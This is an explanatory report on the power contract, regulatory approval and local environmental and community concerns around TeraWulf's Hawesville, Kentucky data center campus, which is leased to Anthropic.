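The two adders make up about 7% of this bill. They are the cooperatives' profit on the contract, which non-profits call margin, because the contract forbids any markup on the energy and capacity. The campus does not pay the surcharges that recover Big Rivers' fuel and environmental costs because it does not use Big Rivers' plants.

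Both adders will rise after three years, by amounts that Big Rivers also redacted. The Commission's staff asked whether the increases would follow inflation. If the increases are smaller than inflation, the adders will lose real value over the 15-year contract.

The transmission charge can change more often, because it follows Big Rivers' federally approved tariff. In March 2026, MISO and Big Rivers asked federal regulators for a "50 basis point" adder for membership in a regional grid organization, according to a notice on govinfo (2026). Such an adder raises the return a utility may earn on its transmission lines by half a percentage point. The campus would pay its share of any increase, and it also pays MISO's charges for regional transmission projects.

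Big Rivers described the contract as having "a minimum 482 MW take or pay obligation for the first 6 years". Take-or-pay normally means that a customer pays for a set quantity even if it uses less. When the attorney general asked where the contract contained this minimum, Big Rivers pointed to the "billing demand", which is the higher of the campus's contracted maximum and its actual peak that month. Billing demand determines the adders and the transmission charge, but not the energy or capacity charges. The guaranteed minimum is therefore about $26 million a year, or 11% of the estimated bill.

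A minimum on energy would do little for other customers, because Big Rivers does not have to buy energy that the campus does not plan to use. The benefit to the cooperatives comes from the $26 million.

Big Rivers did not study its marginal cost, the extra cost of serving the campus, before signing. It told the attorney general that such a study "would result in marginal cost of $0". But Big Rivers will owe MISO perhaps $200 million a year for the campus's power. The $0 figure makes sense only as a net cost, after TeraWulf has repaid the full amount.

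### If the campus does not pay

Most of the risk of an unpaid bill falls on Big Rivers, which must pay MISO whether or not the campus pays. Kenergy has to pass on only the money it collects from the campus, less its own adder. If the campus pays part of a bill, Big Rivers receives a proportional share.

The customer is Justified DataPower, a limited liability company, and the contract includes no guarantee from its parent, TeraWulf. The staff asked Big Rivers who guaranteed the payments and what credit ratings it had checked. Without a parent guarantee, the cooperatives' main protection is collateral, such as a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond, that they can draw on if Justified DataPower fails to pay.

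Capacity requires separate collateral because Big Rivers commits to buying a full year of it at once. Within 45 days of learning the cost, the campus must either prepay for the year or post collateral for the full amount, which would have been at least $38 million at 2025–26 prices. During those 45 days, Big Rivers may be committed to the purchase without holding security for it. The campus can reduce the collateral each month as Big Rivers' remaining obligation shrinks.

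For everything else, the campus must post collateral equal to twice its highest expected monthly bill. By the estimates above, an average month without capacity would cost about $16 million, so the collateral should be at least $32 million. The contract requires two months instead of one because of the billing timetable. The January bill is due on February 20. If the campus does not pay, Kenergy can disconnect it on March 2, after ten days' notice. By then the campus could have used 61 days of power without paying.

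Big Rivers recalculates this collateral every six months and may also do so at the start of any quarter. The amount changes only if the new figure differs by more than 10%, and the campus then has 45 days to provide it, which is too slow to help in a winter storm. The Commission's staff asked whether Big Rivers had considered tying the recalculation to market conditions, and whether requiring more than two months of collateral would make the project impracticable.

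The contract includes emergency billing to deal with sudden price rises. When the campus's outstanding bills exceed the collateral, Big Rivers will invoice the campus daily for the excess. The campus must pay by the next business day, even if it disputes the amount. If it does not, Kenergy can disconnect it without further notice.

At $200 per MWh, the kind of price that closed the smelter in June 2022, the campus would use about $2.3 million of energy a day. If the previous month's $16 million bill were also outstanding, the campus would exhaust $32 million of collateral in about a week, and daily billing would begin. Big Rivers would then have little more at risk than the few days of power the campus had used but not yet paid for.

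Over a holiday weekend, the campus might still use four days of power before a payment came due, which would cost about $20 million at Winter Storm Fern's prices. Big Rivers' entire margin in 2025 was $20 million. A loss of that size would require a price spike, exhausted collateral and a customer unable to pay, all at once. That is unlikely, but Big Rivers overstated the protection when it told the attorney general that the contract "avoids" credit risk. Elsewhere in the same filing, it more accurately described the risk of bad debt as limited to short-term exposure.

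The cooperatives have some further protection. The campus must pay in advance for new grid equipment and cover any cost above the estimate. If its machines disturb the grid, for example by distorting the current, it must also pay for the repair. On ordinary bills, it can withhold a disputed amount only until ten days after it gives notice of the dispute or until the due date, whichever is later.

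The collateral provides much less security for the minimum payments in later years. Kentucky Public Service Commission staff asked why the contract had no penalty for early termination (*Commission Staff's First Request for Information to Big Rivers Electric Corporation*, 2026). Six years of minimum payments come to about $156 million, several times the collateral for monthly bills. If Justified DataPower failed in its second year, the cooperatives could claim direct damages but not lost profits, which the contract excludes. They would also compete with the company's other creditors.

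Century's 2009 contract had no exit fee either. If TeraWulf failed, the harm would be smaller than when Century left, because Big Rivers is not building or keeping any plants for the campus. Other customers would lose the benefit of the adders and the transmission payments but would not have to pay for a new plant.

### Where the extra margin goes

Big Rivers shares part of its margin with customers through its Member Rate Stability Mechanism. The mechanism is based on the times interest earned ratio (TIER), which is a utility's margin plus its interest expense, divided by its interest expense. Lenders use TIER to judge whether a utility can comfortably pay its interest. Big Rivers may keep enough margin to reach a TIER of 1.30. Of any margin above that, 60% pays down regulatory assets, which mostly result from the smelters' departure, and 40% goes to customers as bill credits.

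A June 2026 handout on Big Rivers and TeraWulf gives the figures for 2025. Big Rivers needed a margin of $11.7 million to reach 1.30, which implies interest of about $39 million. It earned $20 million before credits, $8.3 million more than it needed. Sixty percent of that excess is about $5 million, the amount Big Rivers asked in February 2026 to put toward the smelter costs. The other 40%, about $3.3 million, was left for bill credits.

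Big Rivers expects more than $25 million a year from TeraWulf's adder and transmission payments. If its other margins stay above the threshold and its costs do not rise, 60 percent of the extra money ($15 million of the $25 million) will go toward regulatory assets and 40 percent ($10 million) toward credits. This split does not apply to Kenergy's adder. TeraWulf expects Kenergy to use that money to postpone rate increases or otherwise benefit its customers.

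Big Rivers' member cooperatives serve roughly 120,000 homes and businesses. Divided equally, $10 million would give each about $83 a year, or $7 a month. The average household would probably receive less if the credits follow electricity use, because factories use far more than homes. If large industrial customers received half the money, for example, the others would get about $42 a year each. The campus receives no credits.

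The credits also depend on Big Rivers' margins from the rest of its business. If those fell to $5 million in a bad year, the first $6.7 million from TeraWulf would go toward reaching the threshold, leaving $18.3 million to share. Credits would fall to about $7.3 million, or $61 per customer. TeraWulf's money would still make it less likely that Big Rivers would need to raise its rates.

The larger share is for regulatory assets, so it will help customers later rather than lower their bills right away. An extra $15 million a year would be three times what Big Rivers asked to add for 2025 and about 4% of the $361 million in regulatory assets it held at the end of that year.

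### How long the commitments last

The contract has an initial term of 15 years, starting when its prices take effect. If the campus passes 50 MW in September 2027, the term will run from October 2027 to the end of September 2042. Anthropic's lease lasts 20 years, so about its last five years fall outside the initial term.

The contract then renews automatically for five years at a time, but any party can prevent this by giving two years' notice. The cooperatives could use that right to seek higher adders, and TeraWulf could use it to seek lower ones. The campus would be unlikely to lose its electricity altogether, because state law would still oblige Kenergy to serve it, but the price in the lease's final years is much less certain. Any party can also end the contract early if the campus has not reached the starting point for its prices within three years of the contract taking effect.

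The campus can reduce its contracted demand well before the 15 years are over. The wording of the contract suggests that the 482 MW minimum lasts longer than the six years Big Rivers and TeraWulf usually describe. The campus may give notice of a reduction only "after the sixth (6) year", and the reduction begins on the first day of a MISO planning year that starts at least 18 months after the notice.

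With a start in October 2027, the sixth year would end in September 2033. Eighteen months' notice from then would run until April 2035, and the next planning year would begin that June. The minimum would therefore last seven years and eight months, and the extra 20 months are worth about $43 million to the cooperatives at the initial rates. TeraWulf might argue for the shorter reading, since Big Rivers itself told the Commission that the minimum covered the first six years. The plain wording, however, favors the cooperatives.

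The contract sets no floor for the reduction. It divides contracted demand into eight bands, with boundaries every 10 percentage points from 90% down to 30% of 482 MW. Big Rivers' adder per kilowatt rises as demand falls from one band to the next. It redacted the rates, so the public cannot tell how much of Big Rivers' revenue the increases would preserve.

If the campus halved its demand to 241 MW, Big Rivers would have to double the adder to $5.19 per kW per month to keep collecting $15 million a year. At 48 MW, the adder would have to be about $26. The lowest band applies a single rate from zero to 144.6 MW, so revenue within it falls in proportion to demand, down to zero.

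The contract has no similar table for Kenergy's adder or the transmission charge. At the initial rates, if the campus halved its demand, Kenergy would lose about $500,000 a year and Big Rivers would lose about $5 million a year in transmission revenue. Big Rivers could resell the unused transmission capacity, though it found no customer at Hawesville to replace the smelter between 2022 and TeraWulf's arrival. The campus could not take the capacity back without Big Rivers' consent, so TeraWulf has a reason to avoid reducing its demand during a temporary slump.

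### Who loses power first in an emergency

TeraWulf and Big Rivers both presented the contract as protecting households from blackouts. TeraWulf wrote in its energy plan that in an emergency the data center "must shed load before any Rural load is curtailed". Rural load is Big Rivers' term for the homes, farms and small businesses that its member cooperatives serve. WEKU (2026), a Kentucky public radio station, reported that the contract would require TeraWulf to cut its power use in any MISO emergency that pushes demand to its maximum.

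Section 2.12 of the contract is weaker than either description. It lets Big Rivers and Kenergy cut any customer's power to fix local voltage problems, protect the grid or follow MISO's orders. They must cut customers on interruptible rates before the campus, to the extent that this would help. These customers have agreed to interruptions, usually in return for a lower price. In a level 3 emergency, when MISO orders blackouts, the campus "may be curtailed before any other load" apart from those customers.

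The cooperatives therefore may cut the campus before households, but are not required to. The clause explicitly gives them this priority only at level 3. In its April letter to the Commission, Big Rivers claimed a right to cut the campus before all other non-interruptible customers for local voltage problems as well. But the contract only allows the cooperatives to cut "any load" for that purpose, without setting an order among customers who have not agreed to interruptions.

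In practice, Big Rivers would probably reduce the campus's power first. The cooperatives that serve those households own Big Rivers, and reducing one very large load is simpler than rotating blackouts among thousands of homes. If MISO ordered Big Rivers to shed 100 MW, for example, it could take the whole amount from the campus and leave it with 382 MW. Households have good reason to expect this protection, but section 2.12 does not guarantee it.

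The cooperatives could not cut off the campus because of high prices alone. Big Rivers told the attorney general that it would not use a level 3 curtailment to avoid running expensive generation. During a storm like Fern, the campus could keep drawing 482 MW as long as the grid had enough power and TeraWulf paid the bills.

The contract also allows the campus to join MISO's demand response programs, which pay customers for cutting their power use when the grid needs it. Big Rivers has the first right to manage this for the campus and would keep a percentage of the proceeds, though it redacted the figure. If Big Rivers declined because of the risk, TeraWulf could hire a broker. The campus would have to pay any penalty for its own failure to cut its use as promised.

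This would change the order in which customers lose power. Grid operators can call on demand response at level 2, before they order blackouts. An enrolled campus would cut its use earlier than section 2.12 requires, and might help keep an emergency from reaching level 3. TeraWulf can choose whether to enroll, and its tenant would have to accept losing some computing time. The contract provides no payment for cuts that the cooperatives impose under section 2.12.

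### On-site generation and other suppliers

If Big Rivers agreed to a power plant on the campus, the parties would have to negotiate changes to the contract and get the Commission's approval. So far, TeraWulf has disclosed plans for no on-site generation beyond the 10 MW of emergency generators. It intends to apply for an air permit covering emergency equipment such as generators and fire pumps.

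A larger on-site plant could save TeraWulf money by reducing the energy and capacity that Big Rivers buys for the campus. Under the present terms, though, the campus would still pay transmission charges and adders on 482 MW until it could reduce its contracted demand. The $26 million minimum would therefore stay the same even if the plant supplied half of the campus's electricity, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

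Buying from a particular supplier is easier. TeraWulf can ask Big Rivers to arrange contracts with power plants in the MISO region, or with plants elsewhere that have guaranteed transmission into it. These contracts can cover energy, capacity or both, and can replace all or part of the market purchases. TeraWulf can also find a supplier itself, but both cooperatives must agree to the deal. If the supplier demands collateral from Big Rivers, the campus must pay for it.

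A long-term contract could give the campus a steadier price and support a new power plant, depending on its terms. It could also cost more than market power if prices later fell, as Century found after signing its 2009 contract. In its June 2026 answers, Big Rivers described no such contract for Hawesville and planned to use the MISO markets unless TeraWulf asked for something else. Under that plan, the campus will buy power much as the smelter did in its last nine years.

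## Local objections and the developer's answers, February to July 2026

Residents of Hancock County had no say in the power contract, and they learned who would take over the smelter site only when the sale was complete. Over the next six months, many objected to the data center. They worried most about electricity bills, health, water and pollution, and a large share did not trust TeraWulf. Supporters, including the county's top official, Judge/Executive Johnny Roberts, hoped for tax revenue and jobs, though Roberts had questions of his own at the start of the year.

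### A sale without a local vote

In February, Roberts told the Hancock Clarion, the local newspaper, "This was a private sale." *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (Boling, 2026) reports that the county had not recruited TeraWulf and that local officials learned the buyer's name only shortly before the sale closed. The county had wanted the smelter to reopen and, about ten months earlier, had offered to help Century seek federal money for a restart, but Century replied that business conditions did not justify one.

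The project did not need a zoning change, the step that often gives local officials a vote on large industrial projects. Mike Baker, who directs economic development for the Hancock County Industrial Foundation, told the Clarion that the site had been heavy industry for more than 50 years and already had the right zoning. That left the main public decisions to the state, through its environmental permits and the Commission's review of the power contract.

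In an online petition, *Put Hancock County First*, some residents asked the county, the city, Governor Andy Beshear and the Commission to pause approvals until the developer disclosed the project's full effects on energy, the environment and infrastructure. They also wanted enforceable job commitments and a meaningful say in the site's future. They compared the campus unfavorably with Century's planned Oklahoma smelter, which they expected to create about 1,000 permanent jobs.

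### TeraWulf's February meeting

TeraWulf held its first public meeting on February 24 in an elementary school gym, 22 days after buying the site. By the company's count, about 200 people came, or roughly 2% of the county's population. A hiring event the next day drew about 60.

At the meeting, TeraWulf showed 17 slides that presented the campus as a cleaner use of an old industrial site. It promised a cooling system that would take no water from the Ohio River, noise of no more than 55 decibels at the property line, and no smokestacks. The slides also covered electricity, jobs and taxes, but not health or the contamination left by smelting.

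TeraWulf told residents on a slide that the campus would pay "standard industrial electricity rates", but the contract it signed 24 days later applies those rates only until the campus starts paying market prices.

TeraWulf later published what it called a complete timeline of its community engagement, which lists no other public information meeting before the end of July. In the meantime the company met contractors, business groups and the local community college, and answered journalists' questions. It also signed the power contract, announced a second Kentucky campus and leased the first one to Anthropic. Residents had few chances to question the company in person during those five months.

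After the lease announcement, the Clarion put some of their questions to TeraWulf. Tongate reported in *20 Year Lease Signed for TeraWulf Data Center in Hawesville* that, according to the company, the expected environmental impact had not changed since the earlier meetings. TeraWulf also said that the property could support expansion beyond the 401 MW Anthropic had leased, and that the lease provided for a program to support local initiatives. Two days after the announcement, a reader, Kim Hibbard, asked in a comment below the article where the environmental impact study was and how to get a copy.

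### What residents thought

The Clarion received 401 responses to its survey of residents. Boling reported in *Survey shows 62% of Hancock County respondents oppose Hawesville Data Center* that about 62% opposed the data center, 8.5% supported it and 30% were neutral or unsure. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about seven to one. The newspaper did not describe a random sample, and people with strong views are more likely to fill in a survey, so opposition in the whole county may have been lower.

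When asked for the project's biggest drawback, 24% of respondents named electricity use, 21% health, 12% water, 9% pollution, 8% too few jobs and 4% noise or light. Most also named a benefit, usually tax revenue or employment, while 20% saw none. Many people therefore opposed the project while accepting that it would benefit the county.

Distrust may explain part of this. About 64% of respondents had little or no trust that TeraWulf would keep its commitments, and 9% had some or complete trust. Respondents viewed local leaders more favorably, but 49% lacked confidence that those leaders would manage the project responsibly, while 20% were confident.

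### The Commission's meeting on July 27

On July 10 the Kentucky Public Service Commission ordered a meeting at the Hawesville library, giving residents a second public forum. It then moved the meeting to the high school gym in Lewisport. All four commissioners attended. Speakers were to have three to seven minutes each, according to Tongate in *PSC to hold public hearing on TeraWulf data center power agreement*, and other residents could send written comments.

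The Commission had to decide only whether to approve the power contract, and its order ruled out taking evidence at the meeting. Residents could talk about water or noise, and their comments would go into the case record, but nobody would testify under oath or face cross-examination. The Commission ordered Big Rivers to send a representative and encouraged the other parties to do so.

The sign-in sheet in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Public Comments Meeting* (2026) has entries numbered into the 60s. Tate reports in *With More Data Centers On The Horizon, Communities Worry About Rising Electricity* that more than a dozen people spoke, none in favor of the project. TeraWulf's representatives attended but did not speak, and the company declined to comment for the story.

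Gary Elder, a 69-year-old from Lewisport who worked at the smelter for 40 years before retiring in 2015, said his latest electricity bill was $440 and his highest of the previous year was $569. "I can't afford a $1,000, $1,100, $1,200 electric bill," he told the commissioners.

Recent increases gave Elder grounds to worry about bills. Kenergy's average household bill was more than $260 in July, Tate reported, 39% higher than in July 2021. Statewide, bills rose about 21% in that time. The campus was still under construction, so it did not cause the increases, and the power contract makes TeraWulf pay for its own electricity. But after such increases, customers had reason to doubt a promise that a very large new user would cost them nothing. Jamie Van Nostrand, a former chairman of the Massachusetts utility regulator, told Tate that data centers would generally raise rates.

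Jacob Hodge of Lewisport did not believe the contract would protect customers. According to Tate, he argued that, whatever its terms, customers across the country had seen their rates go up after a data center arrived. He also complained that residents could not find out about the project before Century sold the land. Roberts and Baker had been able to find out little more.

Christie Compton, who came from Falls of Rough, outside the county, was expecting her first grandchild and wanted future generations to be able to afford to live in the area. She urged people in eastern Kentucky, where TeraWulf plans its second campus, to press their city councils and county governments, because "local government is the one that lets this stuff come in". That advice was less useful in Hawesville, where the old zoning already allowed the project.

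The Commission also heard from people who welcomed the potential jobs and tax revenue (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). Elder softened a little after talking to Roberts. In August he told Niemeyer that the data center "might not be a bad thing" because of the taxes it could bring, although he still worried about noise, pollution and bills. "We know the good because they're showing it," he said. "We haven't seen the bad yet."

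### Roberts's support

In February, Roberts asked for figures on the project's water use, power use, investment and tax revenue. He wanted "the same assurances the public wants" and told the Clarion that the county would not subsidize electricity at its ratepayers' expense.

On August 13 he endorsed TeraWulf in a letter to the Commission and the state's Energy and Environment Cabinet. He wrote that the company's leaders had consistently made themselves available to residents and officials. "They have earned my confidence through their actions," he wrote, calling the campus a "transformative opportunity" for the county. TeraWulf attached the letter to the energy plan it sent the state the next day.

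Parts of the letter are more cautious. Roberts wrote that TeraWulf "has appeared to demonstrate" transparency and that he was "hopeful" it would be a good corporate citizen over the long term. He asked the Commission to consider the company's record of community engagement, but did not discuss water, noise or contamination. The letter is good evidence that local officials had a working relationship with TeraWulf, but much weaker evidence that residents trusted the company, given the results of the Clarion's survey.

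### Attention from Washington

On July 7 Skibell reported in E&E News, Politico's energy news service, that local pushback had "gotten Washington's attention". She linked the remark to a June 16 story about a powerful House Republican under pressure over data centers back home, but did not name the lawmaker. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee and whose district includes Hancock County, fits the description, but identifying him as the lawmaker is an inference.

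Skibell did not separate objections to Hawesville from objections to other projects. Kentucky utilities had as many as 30 data centers under discussion, according to The Levisa Lazer's *Utilities report as many as 30 data centers under discussion in Kentucky*. In Mason County, a residents' group had been raising concerns about one proposal since at least September 2025.

TeraWulf's second project caused a louder dispute than Hawesville. Days after the company announced a campus in northeastern Kentucky in late May, residents of Boyd County filled a convention center, where some yelled and booed. Hoptown Chronicle's *‘Starting it off shady.’ Residents question NDAs, protections* reported that they objected to the non-disclosure agreements local officials had signed. TeraWulf then held its own meeting in a high school gym, where people repeatedly shouted that they could not hear because the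 sound system was so poor, WEKU reported.

By June 16, TeraWulf's own meeting in February had been the only large public meeting on the Hawesville campus, and the Commission's meeting was still six weeks away. Skibell's remark is therefore better evidence of general opposition to data centers than of a political fight over Hawesville.

### Cooling and water

TeraWulf's main answer to worries about water was closed-loop cooling. The company compared the smelter's use of 550,000 gallons a day with "NO process water withdrawals" at the data center.

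The system passes heat from one sealed set of pipes to the next. Treated water flows past the computers and absorbs their heat. It runs through a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a separate loop of chilled water without the two liquids mixing. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat from the chilled water into another loop. That loop carries it to outdoor coolers, where fans blow air across the pipes. The cooled liquid then flows back to collect more heat.

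Many data centers instead use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water and so need a constant supply. By a rough physical estimate, removing 482 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 4.5 million gallons a day, eight times what the smelter used. TeraWulf's design avoids nearly all of that water use but needs more electricity for fans and chillers.

In June, the Commission's staff asked how much water the campus would still need, and Big Rivers Electric Corporation (2026) filed TeraWulf's sworn answers. Each building's cooling system holds about 1.39 million gallons of liquid. TeraWulf expects to draw 400,000 to 600,000 gallons of this from wells on the site. The rest will arrive as a premixed solution of water and propylene glycol, an antifreeze, in about 150 to 180 tanker loads of 5,500 gallons each. The company expects the liquid to last 10 to 15 years or longer.

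TeraWulf was planning two buildings when it gave those answers, but a later noise study covered three. In November the construction company Fluor signed a contract to build three buildings, according to Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026). If the third building has a system of the same size, the campus will hold about 4.2 million gallons, less than the smelter used in eight days.

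On the hottest days, TeraWulf may also spray water on its outdoor coolers. The water cools the equipment by evaporating, so it does not return to the loop. The company estimated that it would do this for about 150 hours a year and use "less than 1-5%" of the water it has permission to withdraw.

This helps explain why a project that promised to take no river water holds a state withdrawal authorization. TeraWulf has described two uses, the first fill from the wells and the spraying, and neither needs more than a small part of the authorized amount. TeraWulf disclosed only that the amount was no higher than the smelter's old limit, so the company may have kept most of the smelter's allowance.

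If the authorization equals the smelter's actual use, about 200 million gallons a year, the spraying would take 2 million to 10 million gallons a year, an average of 5,500 to 27,500 gallons a day. But TeraWulf would use all of it in 150 hours. On a day with eight hours of spraying, the campus would use roughly 107,000 to 535,000 gallons, and the higher figure is almost as much as the smelter used in a day. Those days would probably come during heat waves, when other users also need more water.

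TeraWulf's claim to use far less water than the smelter is still convincing over a whole year, but its claim to make no withdrawals is unconvincing, because taking water from wells counts as a withdrawal. The authorization might also let it use much more water if the design changed. The company promised in its energy plan only that withdrawals would not rise above the smelter's historical level, which is a far weaker commitment than the one on its slides.

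The quality of the well water is another open question. Century's predecessor found cyanide in one of the site's drinking-water wells in 1985. TeraWulf plans to treat the water in its loops, but it has not said which wells it will use or whether it will treat the water it sprays outdoors.

The Commission's staff also asked for a plan for coolant leaks. TeraWulf answered that sensors would detect leaks, operators could close valves to isolate them, and the company would send staff to any large leak. As an example, it attached a document marked "Not ready for deployment", which gave another facility's procedure for leaks of refrigerant, the fluid inside the chillers.

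Refrigerant usually escapes as a gas, so that procedure would be little help with thousands of gallons of liquid coolant. Each building's system will contain roughly 240,000 to 300,000 gallons of glycol. TeraWulf chose a food-grade type with low toxicity, but a large spill into a stream could still kill fish, because bacteria use up the water's oxygen as they break glycol down.

### Noise

In February TeraWulf promised noise of 55 dBA at the property line and compared it to a household refrigerator. Sound in dBA is measured in decibels and adjusted for the sensitivity of human hearing. A 10-decibel increase is ten times as much sound energy and sounds about twice as loud.

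Comparing 55 dBA to a refrigerator may make it seem milder than it would be outdoors, because a data center's fans run all night instead of switching on and off. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended that noise around homes stay below a day-night average of 55 dBA, a measure that counts nighttime noise as 10 decibels louder. A constant 55 dBA would average about 61 on that measure, and a constant sound would have to stay below 48.6 dBA to meet the guideline.

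TeraWulf's lawyers filed the noise study on August 27 (Cohn, 2026, cover letter), a month after residents spoke at the July meeting and six days after the Commission approved the contract. The consultancy ERM used a computer model to predict the sound from the chillers, transformers, ventilation and generators. The table gives the predicted levels at the nearest homes, from ERM's *Raylan Data Center Noise Assessment Summary Report* (2026). The last column converts each level to a day-night average, assuming constant noise.

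| Homes | Distance from nearest building | Predicted noise | Day-night average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwire Plant Road, Hawesville | 5,700 feet | 45 dBA | 51.4 dBA |
| River Road, Hawesville | 4,400 feet | 46 dBA | 52.4 dBA |
| Humbolt Street, Indiana | 4,200 feet | 47 dBA | 53.4 dBA |
| 4th Street, Indiana | 3,200 feet | 49 dBA | 55.4 dBA |

The Hawesville homes are comfortably within the EPA's guideline, but the homes on 4th Street, across the Ohio River in Indiana, are right at the limit. ERM described all the results as meeting the guideline, although the 4th Street result of 49 dBA is slightly above the limit of 48.6 dBA. The difference is too small to hear and could come from rounding. People in Indiana may hear more of the campus than anyone in Hawesville, and they have no part in Kentucky's approval process.

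The predictions may be a little high for an ordinary day, because ERM wrote that it included the emergency generators at full load. It also modeled low-frequency noise, the hum that carries farthest. On a scale that gives more weight to low sounds, it predicted at most 67 decibels at any home, below the recommended limit of 70. The study covers only the campus's own noise, not existing traffic and industry in the area, and nobody can check the model against measurements until the equipment is running.

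ERM's written results give no level at the property line, so they do not show whether TeraWulf will keep its February promise. A simple calculation suggests it may not do so everywhere. Noise from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the level is 49 dBA at 3,200 feet, it should be about 55 dBA at 1,600 feet and higher closer in, where part of the riverside boundary probably lies. Louder noise there would matter little to residents, since nobody lives on the riverbank, but the company chose the property line as its own standard.

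Residents would also have trouble enforcing any limit. ERM found no state, county or local noise ordinance that applies to the campus. TeraWulf had agreed only to reduce noise "as close as practical" to the EPA's guideline.

### Generators and air emissions

TeraWulf told residents that data centers produce no smoke or industrial manufacturing emissions. The computers emit nothing, but the emergency generators will produce exhaust when they run. ERM expected routine tests of the planned 10 MW of generators about once a month.

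At that size, the generators should be a minor source of pollution. If each test lasted an hour at full power, a year of tests would generate 120 megawatt-hours, which the campus could use in about 15 minutes. The smelter, by comparison, gave off carbon dioxide all day as its anodes burned away. Emissions would be higher in a long blackout or if Big Rivers let TeraWulf install larger generators.

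In August TeraWulf had not yet applied for its air permit. The type of permit it named sets enforceable limits that keep a site below the threshold for stricter federal rules. A study the company had commissioned to model air pollution from the site was unfinished in mid-August. In September, the Kentucky Public Service Commission's list of later filings, *Post Case Referenced Correspondence* (2026), included the noise study but no air study.

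Most of the pollution linked to the campus will come from the power plants that supply the regional grid. The smelter used the same amount of electricity, so at full load the campus will cause no less of this pollution than the smelter did. But the site had been idle since 2022, so the campus will add to current demand, and emissions will rise wherever plants burn more coal or gas to meet it.

### Demolition and contamination

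The old smelter may pose a more immediate risk to people living nearby than the new computers. TeraWulf has to demolish it before the campus can open, and demolition can stir up contaminated dust and soil. In February, TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, Kerri Langlais, promised the Clarion that the company would remove the old structures, including the smokestack, and carry out "full environmental remediation".

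Demolition was in progress by August. TeraWulf said it was voluntarily monitoring the air around the work to protect workers and neighbors, but its energy plan included no readings. Besides its floodplain permit, the company had a permit to control stormwater during construction.

The company also told the state that it was taking part in a brownfield program and had a property management plan. Kentucky's program can protect a buyer from liability for pollution that someone else caused, provided the buyer manages the property safely. Safe management can still mean leaving some contamination in the ground, such as under pavement, as long as people do not come into contact with it. Langlais's promise seems to go further. TeraWulf did not attach the management plan to its filing, so residents could not tell from it how much contamination the company would remove.

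Hibbard asked about the environmental impact study, but TeraWulf listed seven separate studies instead of one. The Commission's staff asked for the completed ones, and Kurtz (2026), a lawyer for the company, filed five on August 18.

| Study | Status on June 29 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I site assessment | Complete | Filed under seal, August 18 |
| Phase II site assessment | Complete | Filed under seal, August 18 |
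| Threatened and endangered species | Complete | Filed August 18 |
| Cultural resources | Complete | Filed August 18 |
| Wetlands | Complete | Filed August 18 |
| Noise | In progress | Filed August 27 |
| Air modeling | In progress | Not among the later filings listed in September |

The sealed studies are the ones most relevant to contamination. A Phase I assessment uses records and an inspection to identify where pollution is likely, and a Phase II assessment normally tests the soil and groundwater for it. Such assessments can affect who pays for a cleanup, so a company may have commercial reasons to keep them private. But these two could have shown residents whether the cyanide and metals the EPA found decades ago are still a problem. TeraWulf's *Motion for Confidential Treatment* (2026) also asked the Commission to keep confidential some of the information the company had given the staff.

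TeraWulf planned to publish an update on demolition and cleanup in the local paper on August 13 and one on noise two weeks later. It also planned a second community meeting for September, at the elementary school, where residents could ask about the sealed assessments and the missing air study. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

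## The state's review and approval, April to August 2026

Big Rivers filed the power contract with the Commission on April 14, 2026, and the Commission approved it unchanged on August 21. In between, the Commission's staff and the state attorney general sent written questions, and Governor Andy Beshear set new requirements for data centers. No witness testified, because nobody asked for a hearing.

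### What the Commission had to decide

Kentucky law allows a utility to charge "fair, just and reasonable" rates and requires its service to be adequate, efficient and reasonable. The Kentucky Public Service Commission cited both tests when it opened the case on May 12. State law also forbids a utility to give one customer an unreasonable preference over others, which matters when a utility negotiates special terms with a single company.

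These tests apply to electric service, and TeraWulf did not need the Commission's permission to build the data center itself. Its energy plan described the campus as "currently being constructed" a week before the ruling. Other state agencies handle the water, floodplain and air permits.

The Commission also had no power over the wholesale market, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates that market and interstate transmission, as The Levisa Lazer explained in a report on another Kentucky dispute. So the Commission could decide how Big Rivers and Kenergy charged the campus, but not what MISO charged Big Rivers or how MISO divided the cost of regional power lines among utilities.

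If the Commission had rejected the contract, the project might have gone ahead anyway, because Kenergy would still have had a duty to serve the site. The parties would probably have had to negotiate new terms. The Commission was also familiar with much of the pricing. TeraWulf pointed out that the contract followed Big Rivers' tariff for large industrial expansions, which the Commission had already approved.

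### Four months of review

Big Rivers had asked for the contract to take effect on May 14. On May 12, the Commission suspended it for five months, until October 13, to investigate whether it was reasonable.

The Commission gave anyone who wanted to become a party eight days to apply. Parties can question the utility, file testimony and request a hearing. Applicants had to show either that they had a special interest nobody else adequately represented or that they could bring out useful facts without disrupting the case. The Commission warned that a general statement about possible effects on rates would not establish a special interest, so an ordinary customer worried about bills would have struggled to qualify.

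The attorney general, Kenergy and TeraWulf applied, and the Commission admitted all three. The attorney general's office, which represents consumers in rate cases, was the only party that had not signed the contract.

On May 27, TeraWulf asked for a ruling by July 27. It told the Commission that it was unlikely to find affordable financing without a "final, non-appealable" order, one that nobody could still challenge in court. A delay could hold up financing and full-scale construction, and therefore the plan to start drawing power in September 2027. The attorney general supported the request for a faster review.

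Big Rivers also wanted a quick approval but asked to keep its original deadline for the first set of answers. On June 17 the Kentucky Public Service Commission shortened the schedule but did not grant TeraWulf's request. The table compares the original timetable with TeraWulf's proposal and the dates in the official docket, Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Case Filings for* (2026).

| Step | Original schedule | TeraWulf's proposal | Actual date |
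|---|---|---|---|
| First questions to Big Rivers | May 28 | May 28 | May 27 and 28 |
| Big Rivers' answers | June 11 | June 4 | June 11 |
| Second questions | June 25 | June 11 | June 17 |
| Big Rivers' answers | July 9 | June 18 | June 29 |
| Deadline to request a hearing or a decision on the record | September 3 | June 30 | July 28 |
| Final order | Suspension to end October 13 | July 27 | August 21 |

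TeraWulf got its ruling 25 days later than it wanted, but 53 days before the suspension would have ended.

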